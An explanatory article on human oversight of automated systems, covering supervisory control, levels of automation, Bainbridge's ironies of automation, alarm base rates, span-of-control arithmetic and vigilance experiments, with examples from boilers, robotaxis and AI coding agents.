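# Human Oversight of Automated Systems: The Operator's Work of Monitoring, Adjusting and Intervening

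## From working a machine to overseeing it

Human oversight of automated systems is the work of watching machines that run largely by themselves, adjusting them, stopping them and answering for what they do. The operator is the person responsible for this work while the system runs, even if they never touch its controls. Operators work in the control rooms of chemical plants and power grids and on the flight decks of airliners. They also include drivers whose cars steer themselves along a highway, radiologists who check the findings of an image-reading program, and programmers who have given a task to an AI agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools.

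Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose vocabulary much of the field still uses, dated the start of automation to roughly the 1940s, with a push from cheap computers in the 1960s. He wrote in *Automation* that those decades had shown that machines had not replaced people and never would, and that usually a machine did the task while a human supervised it. His forecast that machines would never replace people is harder to check than the shift from doing to supervising, which a single boiler is enough to show.

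### One boiler, three arrangements

Suppose a worker uses a thermometer and a fuel valve to keep the water in a boiler at 80 degrees Celsius. The worker reads the thermometer, compares the reading with 80, opens the valve a little if the water is too cool or closes it a little if the water is too hot, then waits and reads again. This cycle of measuring, comparing and acting is a control loop, and the target of 80 degrees is the set point. Feedback is the return of the result to the start of the cycle. Turning the valve changes the water temperature, and the worker uses the new reading to decide on the next adjustment. The reading is also a signal, which is anything the system shows the operator about its state, including lights, alarms, logs and messages.

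This takes skill. Because water heats slowly, a worker who leaves the valve wide open until the thermometer reaches 80 will overshoot, so an experienced worker closes it early.

With a thermostat, the worker turns a dial to 80, and the device measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and moves the valve. The loop is the same as before, but without a person in it. The worker no longer has to read the temperature constantly, turn the valve or know when to close it early, but still has to decide that 80 is the right number, and now has to wonder whether the thermostat works. If its sensor drifts and reads five degrees low, the device will hold the water at 85 while its display shows 80. It takes a second thermometer, or a complaint about scalding taps, to reveal the error.

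In the third arrangement, the worker monitors screens for forty automatic controllers, which hold the temperatures, pressures and water levels of several boilers that heat a hospital. Each controller usually runs without help. The worker's new job is to manage how the controllers affect one another and to coordinate with other people. More steam for the laundry may mean less for the sterilizers, and a fitter about to open a pipe needs to know that no one will send steam through it. An alarm may mean a burst pipe or only a broken sensor, and the worker has to decide which set point to change, whom to telephone and whether to shut a boiler down.

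*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* states that automation changes human work more than it removes it, citing the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's remark that the operator of an automated system is left either to monitor or to take over. In *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023) compared the labor behind traditional and automated taxi services and concluded that even in taxis without drivers, the operator's role had changed form rather than disappeared.

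### Supervisory control

Sheridan calls the boiler operator's new role supervisory control. A machine runs the control loop, and a person sets its targets, watches it and steps in when needed. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) quotes a 1992 definition in which operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer", and the computer itself closes the loop with the process.

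Supervisory control has two loops, one inside the other, which Sheridan (1984) diagrammed in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*. The inner loop connects a computer to the physical process and runs continuously. The outer loop connects the person to a second computer, which accepts commands in terms a human can use and passes them to the first. Distance or delay often separates the two computers, so the person may be in another building or may learn of an event only after it has happened. The operator of the forty controllers works only in the outer loop.

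Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions. In the boiler room they look like this:

1. **Plan.** Before the shift, the operator works out how much heat the hospital will need, what the boilers can stand, and what to give up first if there is not enough.
2. **Teach.** The operator turns the plan into instructions for the computer: set points, schedules, a rule to fire the second boiler when pressure falls below some value.
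3. **Monitor.** While the controllers run, the operator checks that events follow the plan and looks for failures.
4. **Intervene.** The operator takes over when the automatic task is finished, or interrupts it in an emergency to give it a new goal.
5. **Learn.** Afterward the operator works out what went wrong or well, and plans the next shift differently.

The number five is a convention. Sheridan listed six functions in the 1984 report, where he counted discovering a failure separately, and six again in *Automation*, where he counted diagnosing problems separately. The functions also don't always follow the listed order. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which applies the scheme to software developers who supervise AI coding agents, stresses two paths back to earlier functions. The short one goes from intervening back to teaching, when the supervisor corrects the instructions mid-task,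 and the long one goes through learning back to planning. Monitoring tends to get the most attention because it takes up the most time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that most of the value comes from supervision before and after the run, since a person who checked everything the machine did would defeat the purpose of having it.

### How much the machine decides

A thermostat and a self-driving car both run their own control loops, but they leave very different amounts for the person to do. Automation comes in degrees (Wickens, Hollands and colleagues, 2015, *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*). In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank, working on remotely controlled underwater robots, proposed a scale of ten levels. At level 1, the human does the whole task. At level 4, the computer selects an action and the human chooses whether or not to perform it,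 in the wording used by GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems. At level 10, the machine does the whole task without human involvement.

The scale was used much more widely than its inventors expected, and Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken it. Its weakness is that a single number doesn't show which part of the job the machine does, since a system can do all of the measuring and none of the deciding, or the reverse.

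A rival vocabulary places the person in, on or over "the loop". A human in the loop approves each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches and can interrupt. A human over the loop sets goals and reviews results but has little control over individual actions. The practical difference between the first two is that, if the person does nothing, a system with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) uses that default to formally define a human on the loop as someone who can veto, modify or confirm a process that would have finished without them.

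The same person can hold several of these positions within one system. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card produced with the British defense laboratory Dstl, gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then searches for its target with its own radar and steers itself to it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance, so the phrase is unclear unless the loop is specified. Designers of AI agents also deliberately involve people in some steps and not others. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of specifications for agents that work in repeated cycles and found that 36 percent included human approval, concentrated on actions that destroy something, touch a live system, spend money or reach outsiders.

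The phrase "human in the loop" has also come to cover several jobs. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), it meant the person who prevents harm in aviation, the person who authorizes an attack in the debate over autonomous weapons, and the person whose corrections served as training data in machine learning. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues go further and would drop the metaphor for most decision software. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, whereas a control loop carries instructions back to the thing under control. A firm can therefore advertise a human in the loop when that person only receives information. The complaint is fair when an official sees a score but cannot change the outcome. It has less force when the system waits for an answer, because the person's reply is then an instruction.

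### Several people in several places

All these terms refer to "the human", as if there were only one. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks this has confused the argument between robotaxi companies and their critics over whether remote staff are "drivers" or "assistants". His *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* instead lists six roles, each of which a person can fill on site or remotely.

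| Role | What the person does | On site | At a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Runs at least one control loop continuously | Driver steering an ordinary car | Driver with a steering wheel in an office |
| Supervision | Watches throughout and steps in unasked | Driver of a car that keeps its own lane | Watcher with an emergency stop button |
| Decision | Answers a question from the system | Occupant who approves a lane change | Assistant who says whether a light is red |
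| Response | Handles a situation the automation cannot | Crew that travels to a crash | Team that plans a way out for a stuck car |
| Standby | Stays alert and available for another role | Crew waiting near the vehicles | Staff pool in an operations center |
| Maintenance | Keeps the equipment fit to run | Mechanic at the depot | Technician who diagnoses a warning light |

The roles people most often confuse are supervision and decision. A supervisor has to notice trouble unprompted, whereas someone in the decision role can wait for the machine to detect it and prompt them for a decision.

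Oversight roles can be spread across teams and countries, as they are at Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person to some 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents hold the decision role, since they answer requests from the cars but do not watch them, and a specialist team among them handles the response after a collision. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Tesla told a Senate inquiry that its remote staff may also operate a car themselves, driving it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

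Two Waymo incidents show the difference between making a decision for an automated car and responding to an accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the first in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Nobody was hurt. In the second incident, a car in Santa Monica, California, struck a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB found that an agent, also in Novi, called the emergency number and later directed the car to the curb.

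Waymo says its agents give advice, which the driving system can reject. Koopman replies that sending a question is pointless if the answer cannot change what the system does. The sequence of events in Austin supports Koopman's argument, though the NTSB's account is preliminary.

The same applies outside vehicles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a hospital example in which no one could oversee an image-reading tool alone. A radiologist overrides a wrong finding, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many cases, a committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it.

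### A social role

Once automatic controllers move the valves, an operator's strength and dexterity seldom matter. The role is social in the sense that the operator's contribution comes from their position among other people.

Authority is the most obvious part of oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes oversight as an explicitly assigned activity, usually carried out by someone with the authority to influence what the system does. Any visitor to the boiler room could press the stop button, but only the operator has the hospital's permission to press it on a freezing night, when doing so would leave the wards cold. To use that permission well, the operator has to know what other people want, and Sheridan's 1984 report includes "determining what is wanted" among the supervisor's activities. A controller can hold 80 degrees to within a tenth of a degree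 without any information about whether the laundry has closed for the day. The operator gets that information by asking the laundry staff, and spends a good part of the shift talking to them and to others, such as the fitter in the pipe shaft, the ward that has no hot water, and the colleague who takes over at ten.

Someone must answer for what an automated system does. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) writes that "a machine cannot be accountable". A driver who phones a friend for advice is still accountable for acting on it, but a robotaxi that asks a remote assistant the same question cannot be. Koopman would therefore hold the assistant and the employer accountable, to the degree that they could have avoided the harm.

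This work resembles management, and Sheridan compared the two, saying that a model of the operator's relation to automation is about as hard to pin down as a model of "management". *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* likens the automatic system to "a talented assistant" whose work the operator must judge before deciding whether to help. The likeness is imperfect because a foreman can find out whether a new worker has understood the job by asking, but an operator cannot question a boiler controller.

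Two philosophers described the operator's position before engineers named it. In the *Grundrisse*, notebooks that Karl Marx wrote in 1857 and 1858, the worker in a mechanized factory becomes a "watchman and regulator" who "steps to the side of the production process". Marx thought production would come to depend less on hours of direct labor and more on people's collective understanding of nature. In 1958, the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon compared the human to the conductor of an orchestra, whom the musicians need in order to play together, and rejected the picture of a man standing guard over mechanical slaves. A conductor works among the players and has to know the music, and Simondon likewise wanted technicians who understood how their machines worked and could fit them to one another. They would need to know more than Marx's watchman, who could do his job knowing only what normal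 operation looks like.

Neither picture guarantees the worker any power. The Brooklyn Rail's *What Do (Digital) Bosses Do?* describes long-haul truckers whose cabs have cameras that track their eye movements and whose employers can disable the truck remotely. The essay distinguishes planning production, which any complex process needs, from disciplining the workers. The operator's role belongs with planning, but an operator can also be subject to discipline, as these truckers are while they oversee their machines.

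### Where hands are still needed

The move from physical to social work is never complete, because intervening can mean taking the controls. Koopman's supervisor may have to grab a steering wheel or hit an emergency stop. The operator of an experimental robot arm at MIT in the late 1970s could take over from the computer by pulling on the control stick. But the stick and the arm were often in different positions at that moment, so the operator had to deal with the mismatch before doing anything useful.

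A person also gets less information from watching than from doing. Someone who steers by hand feels each command as they give it, but *Embodied Supervision* (2024) points out that a supervisor sees the target and the result without sensing the command in between. The paper proposes having the supervisor passively hold a control that the automation moves, in the hope that they will better anticipate what comes next. Shoshana Zuboff found a similar loss among paper-mill workers after computers moved them from the machinery to the screen. In the boiler room, operators can't learn the knack of closing the valve early from a display.

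Operators cannot fix some faults from a screen. Robotaxi companies need crews who can travel to a wreck, and Koopman mentions gig workers who come out to shut a door a passenger left open. If the fuel valve on the boiler jams, somebody has to go downstairs and close it by hand.

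## What theory says a supervisor can and cannot do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that the way engineers automate creates problems for operators. Engineers automate a plant partly to make it depend less on its operators, but the more advanced the controls become, the more the plant may depend on what an operator does. Bainbridge called this an irony because the result is the opposite of what people expected. Operators may also be out of practice when they have to step in. For example, someone who goes to close a jammed fuel valve may not have turned one by hand for a year. The five-page paper deals mostly with process plants, with some examples from flight decks. It relies on reasoning and other researchers' studies, and reports no new experiment.

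### The operator's leftover tasks

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge saw two problems with this. First, designers' own mistakes can cause much of the trouble in a running plant, although the people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them. Second, designers cannot automate everything. The operator keeps whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, such as dealing with a burst pipe in the boiler room. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, with little support for any of them.

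Some of these tasks take manual skill. Experienced operators can bring a process smoothly to a new temperature with few adjustments, while a beginner's corrections make the temperature swing above and below the target. Experienced operators know how far to turn a valve and when, but this skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner when taking over. Such an operator will also struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own overcorrection. People usually have to take over because something has already gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual and extra work is hardest to handle.

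In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch describes a closely matching accident at sea. A cruise ship's officer took over steering from a navigation computer that was turning the ship too sharply, but his corrections enlarged the swings until the ship heeled 24 degrees.

Knowledge is also harder to recall when it is rarely used, and Bainbridge thought that people come to understand how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Operators also need knowledge that lasts only for a shift. Someone running a plant by hand keeps in mind predictions about what it will do next and partly formed plans. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room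 15 to 30 minutes early to build up this picture, but an operator who has to take over suddenly does not have that time.

People cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens, a limit Bainbridge took from Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments. So an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults, and somebody must notice if the alarm fails. The operator is unlikely to notice, because people stop checking equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a written log was the classic way to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

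Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Suppose one of the boilers springs a slow leak. The controller opens the feedwater valve wider and wider to hold the water level, so the level on the operator's screen stays where it should be. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate, and the level drops. A worker opening the valve by hand would have wondered hours earlier why the boiler needed so much water. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft then went into a spiraling dive before the pilots recovered it.

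### What a person can still judge

Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony than these that a company installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing so. If engineers can fully specify a decision, the computer will make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.

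She answered that an operator can judge only at a higher level, by asking whether the computer's decisions are "acceptable". The hospital's boiler operator cannot confirm that a program has found the cheapest way to run forty controllers without redoing its calculation, but can see that the plan leaves a ward cold on the night of an operation, because that requires knowing only what the hospital needs.

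Even this answer troubled her, because if the company chose the computer on the grounds that human judgment was not good enough for the task, it is unclear which of the computer's decisions the human should accept. She concluded that the monitor had "an impossible task". That conclusion is too strong for the boiler room, where people can recognize a bad decision because a ward gets cold. It fits better where nobody can recognize a bad result until long afterward, or where the right decision looks wrong to a person.

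Monitoring also wears people down. Bainbridge called it one of the worst types of job, very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire or keep up the abilities needed to handle that responsibility. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge thought the response to a failure should depend largely on how fast the failure develops and how easily the process can be stopped. She did not propose going back to manual control.

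| The failure | Her recommendation |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Let the automatic system shut the process down |
| The process can run on safely for several minutes | Let the operator work out what is happening and then act |
| There is less time than that, but more than a few seconds | Train operators until their first responses are automatic, and automate any steps they cannot fit in |
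| Harm follows within seconds and without warning | Install a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs |

If no reliable automatic response exists for the fastest failures, and their cost is unacceptable, she thought that nobody should build the process.

To keep operators' skills alive, Bainbridge suggested that they control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators where that was impossible. A crude simulator can teach how a process basically behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to concentrate on general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures can't cover such faults either, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Operators of the most reliable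 plants get the least practice, so those plants may need to spend the most on training.

For monitoring, she wanted alarms on rare faults and, if necessary, alarms on the alarms. Displays should show the target next to the actual value. The automatic system should monitor its own corrections for unusual movement, which would expose the leaking boiler, and its failures should be obvious. If a person must follow its decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by a method and at a pace that the person can follow, even when another method would be technically better. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the same dilemma for AI systems that act faster than people can react, because slowing them to a speed that people can supervise gives up part of their value.

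She also considered reversing the roles, with the computer advising a person who stays in control. The evidence was mixed. In one study she cites, computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

Accidents have become rarer since 1983, while automation has spread. Strauch, who had retired from the NTSB, recalls that two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States when Bainbridge wrote. As of 2017, the country's most recent fatal commercial jet accident had been in 2013. He still considers Bainbridge's ironies unresolved, because pilots in later accidents made the kinds of error she described. His cases all fit her argument, so they cannot show how often automation causes such errors or how often it prevents others. Bainbridge's reasoning predicts how an operator will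 fail when the automation fails, but not whether automation makes a plant safer.

Her argument now appears often in writing about AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies it directly, and reports that experienced programmers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the application to software agents "analogical rather than measured".

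### Whether there is time to act

Bainbridge sorted failures by speed, and a simple sum makes her point exact. Count from the first sign of trouble. An intervention succeeds only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < time to harm.

Subtract the time an action takes to work from the time to harm, and what remains is the operator's time budget.

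Suppose the feedwater pump on a boiler stops, and the tubes will overheat ten minutes after the water level starts to fall. The operator needs two minutes to notice the alarm, three to work out that the pump has failed, one to decide what to do, and two to get downstairs and open a bypass valve. The water takes another minute to arrive, which brings the total to nine minutes and leaves one to spare. If the door to the stairs is locked and the key takes two minutes to find, the tubes overheat a minute before the water reaches them.

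In its 2007 guidance on fires, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks nuclear plants to show that operators can diagnose the need for an action, reach the place, do the work and confirm the result before harm occurs. A demonstration on an ordinary day is not enough, because a real fire brings smoke and stiff valve wheels, and people work more slowly in breathing apparatus. One exercise suggested that the time available should be twice the demonstrated time, which would be 18 minutes for the boiler. The NRC published this doubling as an illustration, not a requirement.

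Some of the time available to respond may pass before the operator has any sign of a problem. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* counts this delay before the first cue separately from the time for diagnosis and for action. Training cannot shorten the delay, but a better sensor might.

Haste also makes people less reliable. For a 1982 analysis, the NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful first phase of an emergency and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic safety controls would fail once in 10,000. The NRC used these assumptions to set priorities and called the uncertainties very large. If the assumptions are even roughly right, the case for an automatic response is strongest at the start of an emergency, and the operator becomes more useful later.

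Some automated systems act too quickly for a person to intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* gives the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can veto the braking as it happens, but a person can adjust the system's sensitivity and triggering distance beforehand.

An approval step removes the time limit if the process can safely wait. An AI agent that asks before deleting a file will wait all night for an answer, whereas someone who reads about the deletion in a log the next morning is too late to intervene unless there is a backup. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore puts human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome. But a programmer who has to approve hundreds of harmless actions has little reason to think about each one and soon stops reading them, a habit that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue".

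### When most alarms are false

When faults are rare, even a good alarm can be false most of the times it sounds. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the alarm catches 99 percent of faults but also sounds in 1 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. Only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real, though many people would guess that almost all of them are.

In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, and the alarm will sound for 99 of them. The alarm will also sound for 1 percent of the 99,900 checks without a fault, or 999 times. The operator will therefore hear 1,098 alarms, of which only 99, or about one in eleven, are real.

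Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

P(fault | alarm) = P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) ÷ P(alarm)

= (0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999)

= 0.00099 ÷ 0.01098 ≈ 0.09

The vertical bar means "given". The denominator adds the probabilities of a true alarm and a false alarm. False alarms dominate it because fault-free checks outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1.

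An operator who ignores such an alarm may be reasoning well. If one alarm in eleven is real, going to look is worthwhile only if missing a fault would be more than about eleven times as bad as going to look. A slightly warm pump may not meet that threshold, but a boiler that could explode certainly does, and the operator should go every time. However, both faults may set off the same buzzer, and the operator learns from experience that it nearly always means nothing. Someone who stops responding misses 99 of the 100 faults that the device detected. Strauch notes that operators have silenced alarms after repeated false ones.

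A more sensitive alarm hardly helps. Even if it detected every fault, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise that share to about half. Adding a second alarm with the same error rates would help more, since the chance of a real fault when both sound is about 91 percent. This holds only if the two alarms err independently. If both are wired to the same broken sensor, the second gives the operator no new information.

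*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* judges messages from AI agents by whether engineers learn to ignore them. Each message should state the outcome at stake, include a question the engineer can answer in one line, and give the reason the system cannot decide for itself. People should also inspect a sample of unflagged cases, including difficult ones, which is one practical answer to Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm has failed.

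### How many machines one person can mind

If machines seldom need help, one person can look after several. The standard estimate of this span of control is

machines per person = (time a machine runs unattended + time one intervention takes) ÷ time one intervention takes.

If a machine runs for 58 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one operator can mind 30 such machines, since (58 + 2) ÷ 2 = 30.

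This assumes that the machines need attention one at a time. If all 30 need it at once, as can happen after a power cut or a faulty software update, the last machine waits 58 minutes while the operator attends to the other 29. Even without such an event, an operator with 30 machines is busy for all 60 minutes of the hour.

The time budget gives a stricter limit. If a machine in trouble can safely wait 10 minutes, and the operator must be able to cope when all the machines need help at once, the limit is six machines, because the sixth has to wait while the operator spends 2 minutes on each of the other five. For 30 machines, an employer would hire one operator to cover the average load or five to cover the worst case. Firms that provide remote assistance for driverless cars face the same choice, although a pool of assistants can share an uneven load better than one person can.

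The formula's result also depends on what counts as an intervention. Bainbridge cites evidence that people need time to shift from monitoring to controlling. If the operator spends 4 minutes finding out what state the machine is in before doing the 2 minutes of work, each intervention takes 6 minutes, and the number of machines one operator can supervise falls from 30 to 10.

### How much a person's answer can change

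*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by whether the operator can affect the result. The calculations above do not show this, even for an operator who is present, alert and in time. The paper uses the oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause at certain steps, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person, who need not be right or even consistent. A question counts as "real" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. The power to stop the machine does not count, since stopping produces no result.

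| Arrangement | Real questions | A route planner of this kind | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Shows one route, which the driver takes or refuses | Fatigue, too much trust, lack of courage to stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Shows several routes, and the driver picks one | A confusing display, or one poor judgment with no second check |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | Asks when, why and with whom the driver is traveling, and may suggest the train | Tiredness and bias that build up, or many questions that change little |

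Chiodo and colleagues use "trivial" in a mathematical sense and accept that a person who can only stop a machine may do crucial safety work. In trivial monitoring, the machine's result depends only on its input, whoever is watching. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the program consults its source once and returns the answer as its output. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can consult the source repeatedly and use each answer to choose the next question. With the same person as the source, involved interaction can solve the most problems.

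The classes describe a person's influence in principle. A route planner with 20 fixed yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to one with a single list of 2^20 routes (more than a million), although a driver can answer the questions but cannot read the whole list.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* instead distinguishes being in the loop from being on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. Someone in the loop is a "gate", and someone on the loop is a "switch". An official who must sign every decision, and can only sign or refuse, is a gate and so fully in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues would class the same official as a trivial monitor, because only a refusal changes anything. Both descriptions are correct, and a company could truthfully advertise the first even though the second better describes the official's working day.

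The class of oversight affects how easily responsibility can be assigned. After an accident under trivial monitoring or endpoint action, an investigator can easily establish that the person chose to use the system and either accepted its output or picked from it. The person may have known little about how the system produced that output. An involved interaction is easier to explain because each question reveals something of what the machine is doing. But the result comes from many entangled contributions, and it may be impossible to say which of them led to the harm. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility unavoidable, though they argue for it from the structure of the arrangements and do not prove it as a theorem. Some designs, such as a long exchange of pointless questions, make both difficult.

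The person who pressed "approve" may not have been able to prevent the harm. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes someone who is blamed for a system they had little control over, and trivial monitoring easily puts people in that position. Chiodo and colleagues recommend giving the person more than a stop button where possible, and oppose making that person solely liable in any of the three arrangements. Where nobody can tell how much each party contributed to the harm, they point to British asbestos cases, in which courts made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused.

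### Dividing the work by who is better at it

An older way to divide work between people and machines is to give each task to whichever does it better. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared their abilities for this purpose. The comparison became known as Fitts's list, or mockingly as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". People are better at improvising and exercising judgment, for instance, while machines are better at responding quickly and repeating a task without tiring.

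Bainbridge, following other critics, objected that the list ignores how tasks depend on one another. A thermostat holds 80 degrees better than a worker does, so the list assigns control of the valve to the thermostat. But the worker learned how the boiler behaves by turning the valve. The list still assigns diagnosis to the worker, whose ability to do it will now fade. Automating the easy parts of a job can therefore make the hard parts harder. The list also leaves out motivation.

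Human strengths are not always worth copying in machines. "Graceful degradation", which means that performance declines gradually under strain instead of collapsing suddenly, is listed among the human advantages. Bainbridge did not want it in computers, because a gradual decline is harder to detect.

Whether a person or a machine does better also depends on the workload. In research by Ephrath and Young that Bainbridge cites, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a busy cockpit simulator performance was better with an autopilot. A fixed list of what each does better cannot capture this. Relative ability is still a sensible starting point for dividing the work, but it is a mistake to treat abilities as fixed, because the division of work will change them.

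Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, trace the mistake to a "substitution principle", the assumption that a designer can replace a person with a machine without changing anything else. The assumption holds only if the parts of a system do not affect one another. They cite a study of operating rooms where a new patient monitor was meant to help anesthesia teams follow blood pressure. Before each procedure, technicians had to connect the cables, label the channels and rearrange the display into a usable layout, which the staff came to call the "normal" screen.

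### Variability as an asset

The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker conclude more broadly from such workarounds that variation in what people do is "an indispensable asset". They say their field, human factors, which studies how people and equipment work together, has treated this variation as a defect to reduce through training, procedures, design and automation.

Hollnagel and Dekker start from the difference between work as imagined and work as done. A designer or manager has to imagine a job before anyone does it, and will always leave something out. The operator fills the gap by doing something the plan did not contain. They argue that systems mostly run well because people make up for flaws in the design. Making everyone follow the procedure exactly would leave those flaws in place and prevent people from making up for them.

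The designer of an interface can treat the operator as a machine without intending to. A program has a fixed set of internal states and accepts a fixed set of inputs in each. If the operator gives an input outside that set, the program ignores it, falls back to a default or misreads it. The designer therefore has to assume that the operator will read every display as intended and choose one of the expected replies, as another machine of the same kind would. A menu limits the operator to those replies, so an operator facing a situation that the menu does not cover may have no way to tell the system.

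Hollnagel and Dekker's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed after software that the pilots did not know about repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no training for the new model. No procedure fitted what the crews faced. Hollnagel and Dekker say the crews had no chance to prepare for it because of the secrecy.

The argument is a needed correction to Fitts's view of the person as the more fallible component, but it rests on selected cases, so we cannot tell from it how often departures from the plan help and how often they do damage. The officer who took the wheel of the cruise ship also departed from what the automation would have done. Hollnagel and Dekker want to keep variability "within acceptable limits", but they give no rule for setting those limits before an event that nobody has imagined. They advise finding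 out how people really do the work, with questions such as "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do?"

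## Laboratory experiments on watching and checking

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on attention from experiments that Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, ran for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. The air force suspected that radar operators missed more signals the longer they kept watch. Researchers can test such a suspicion in a laboratory by giving two groups the same faults to find, changing one thing about how they work, and counting what each group misses.

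### Watching for rare signals

In Mackworth's Clock Test, a person watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours. Now and then the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. Detection fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events over time the vigilance decrement.

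Detection recovered when Mackworth interrupted the watch with a telephone call, so tired eyes were probably not the cause. Later researchers have debated whether watchers get worse at telling a double jump from an ordinary step, or see as well as before but want to be surer before they press the key. The number of times they press for nothing helps to decide between these explanations, because it should fall if people have grown more cautious but not if they simply see less well. Some caution is sensible, since a watcher who expected many jumps and has seen few has good reason to doubt the next one, much as the boiler operator has good reason to doubt the buzzer.

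### A machine that watches too

Mackworth's volunteers had no help, but most operators now watch a system that also monitors itself. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a flight simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers recorded how many of those the participants caught.

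For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. The researchers called this complacency, which means checking a system too little because it has usually been right. The term doesn't quite fit, because some of the constant routines always detected a low share of malfunctions. People may stop watching an automated system once it becomes predictable, even if it isn't very good.

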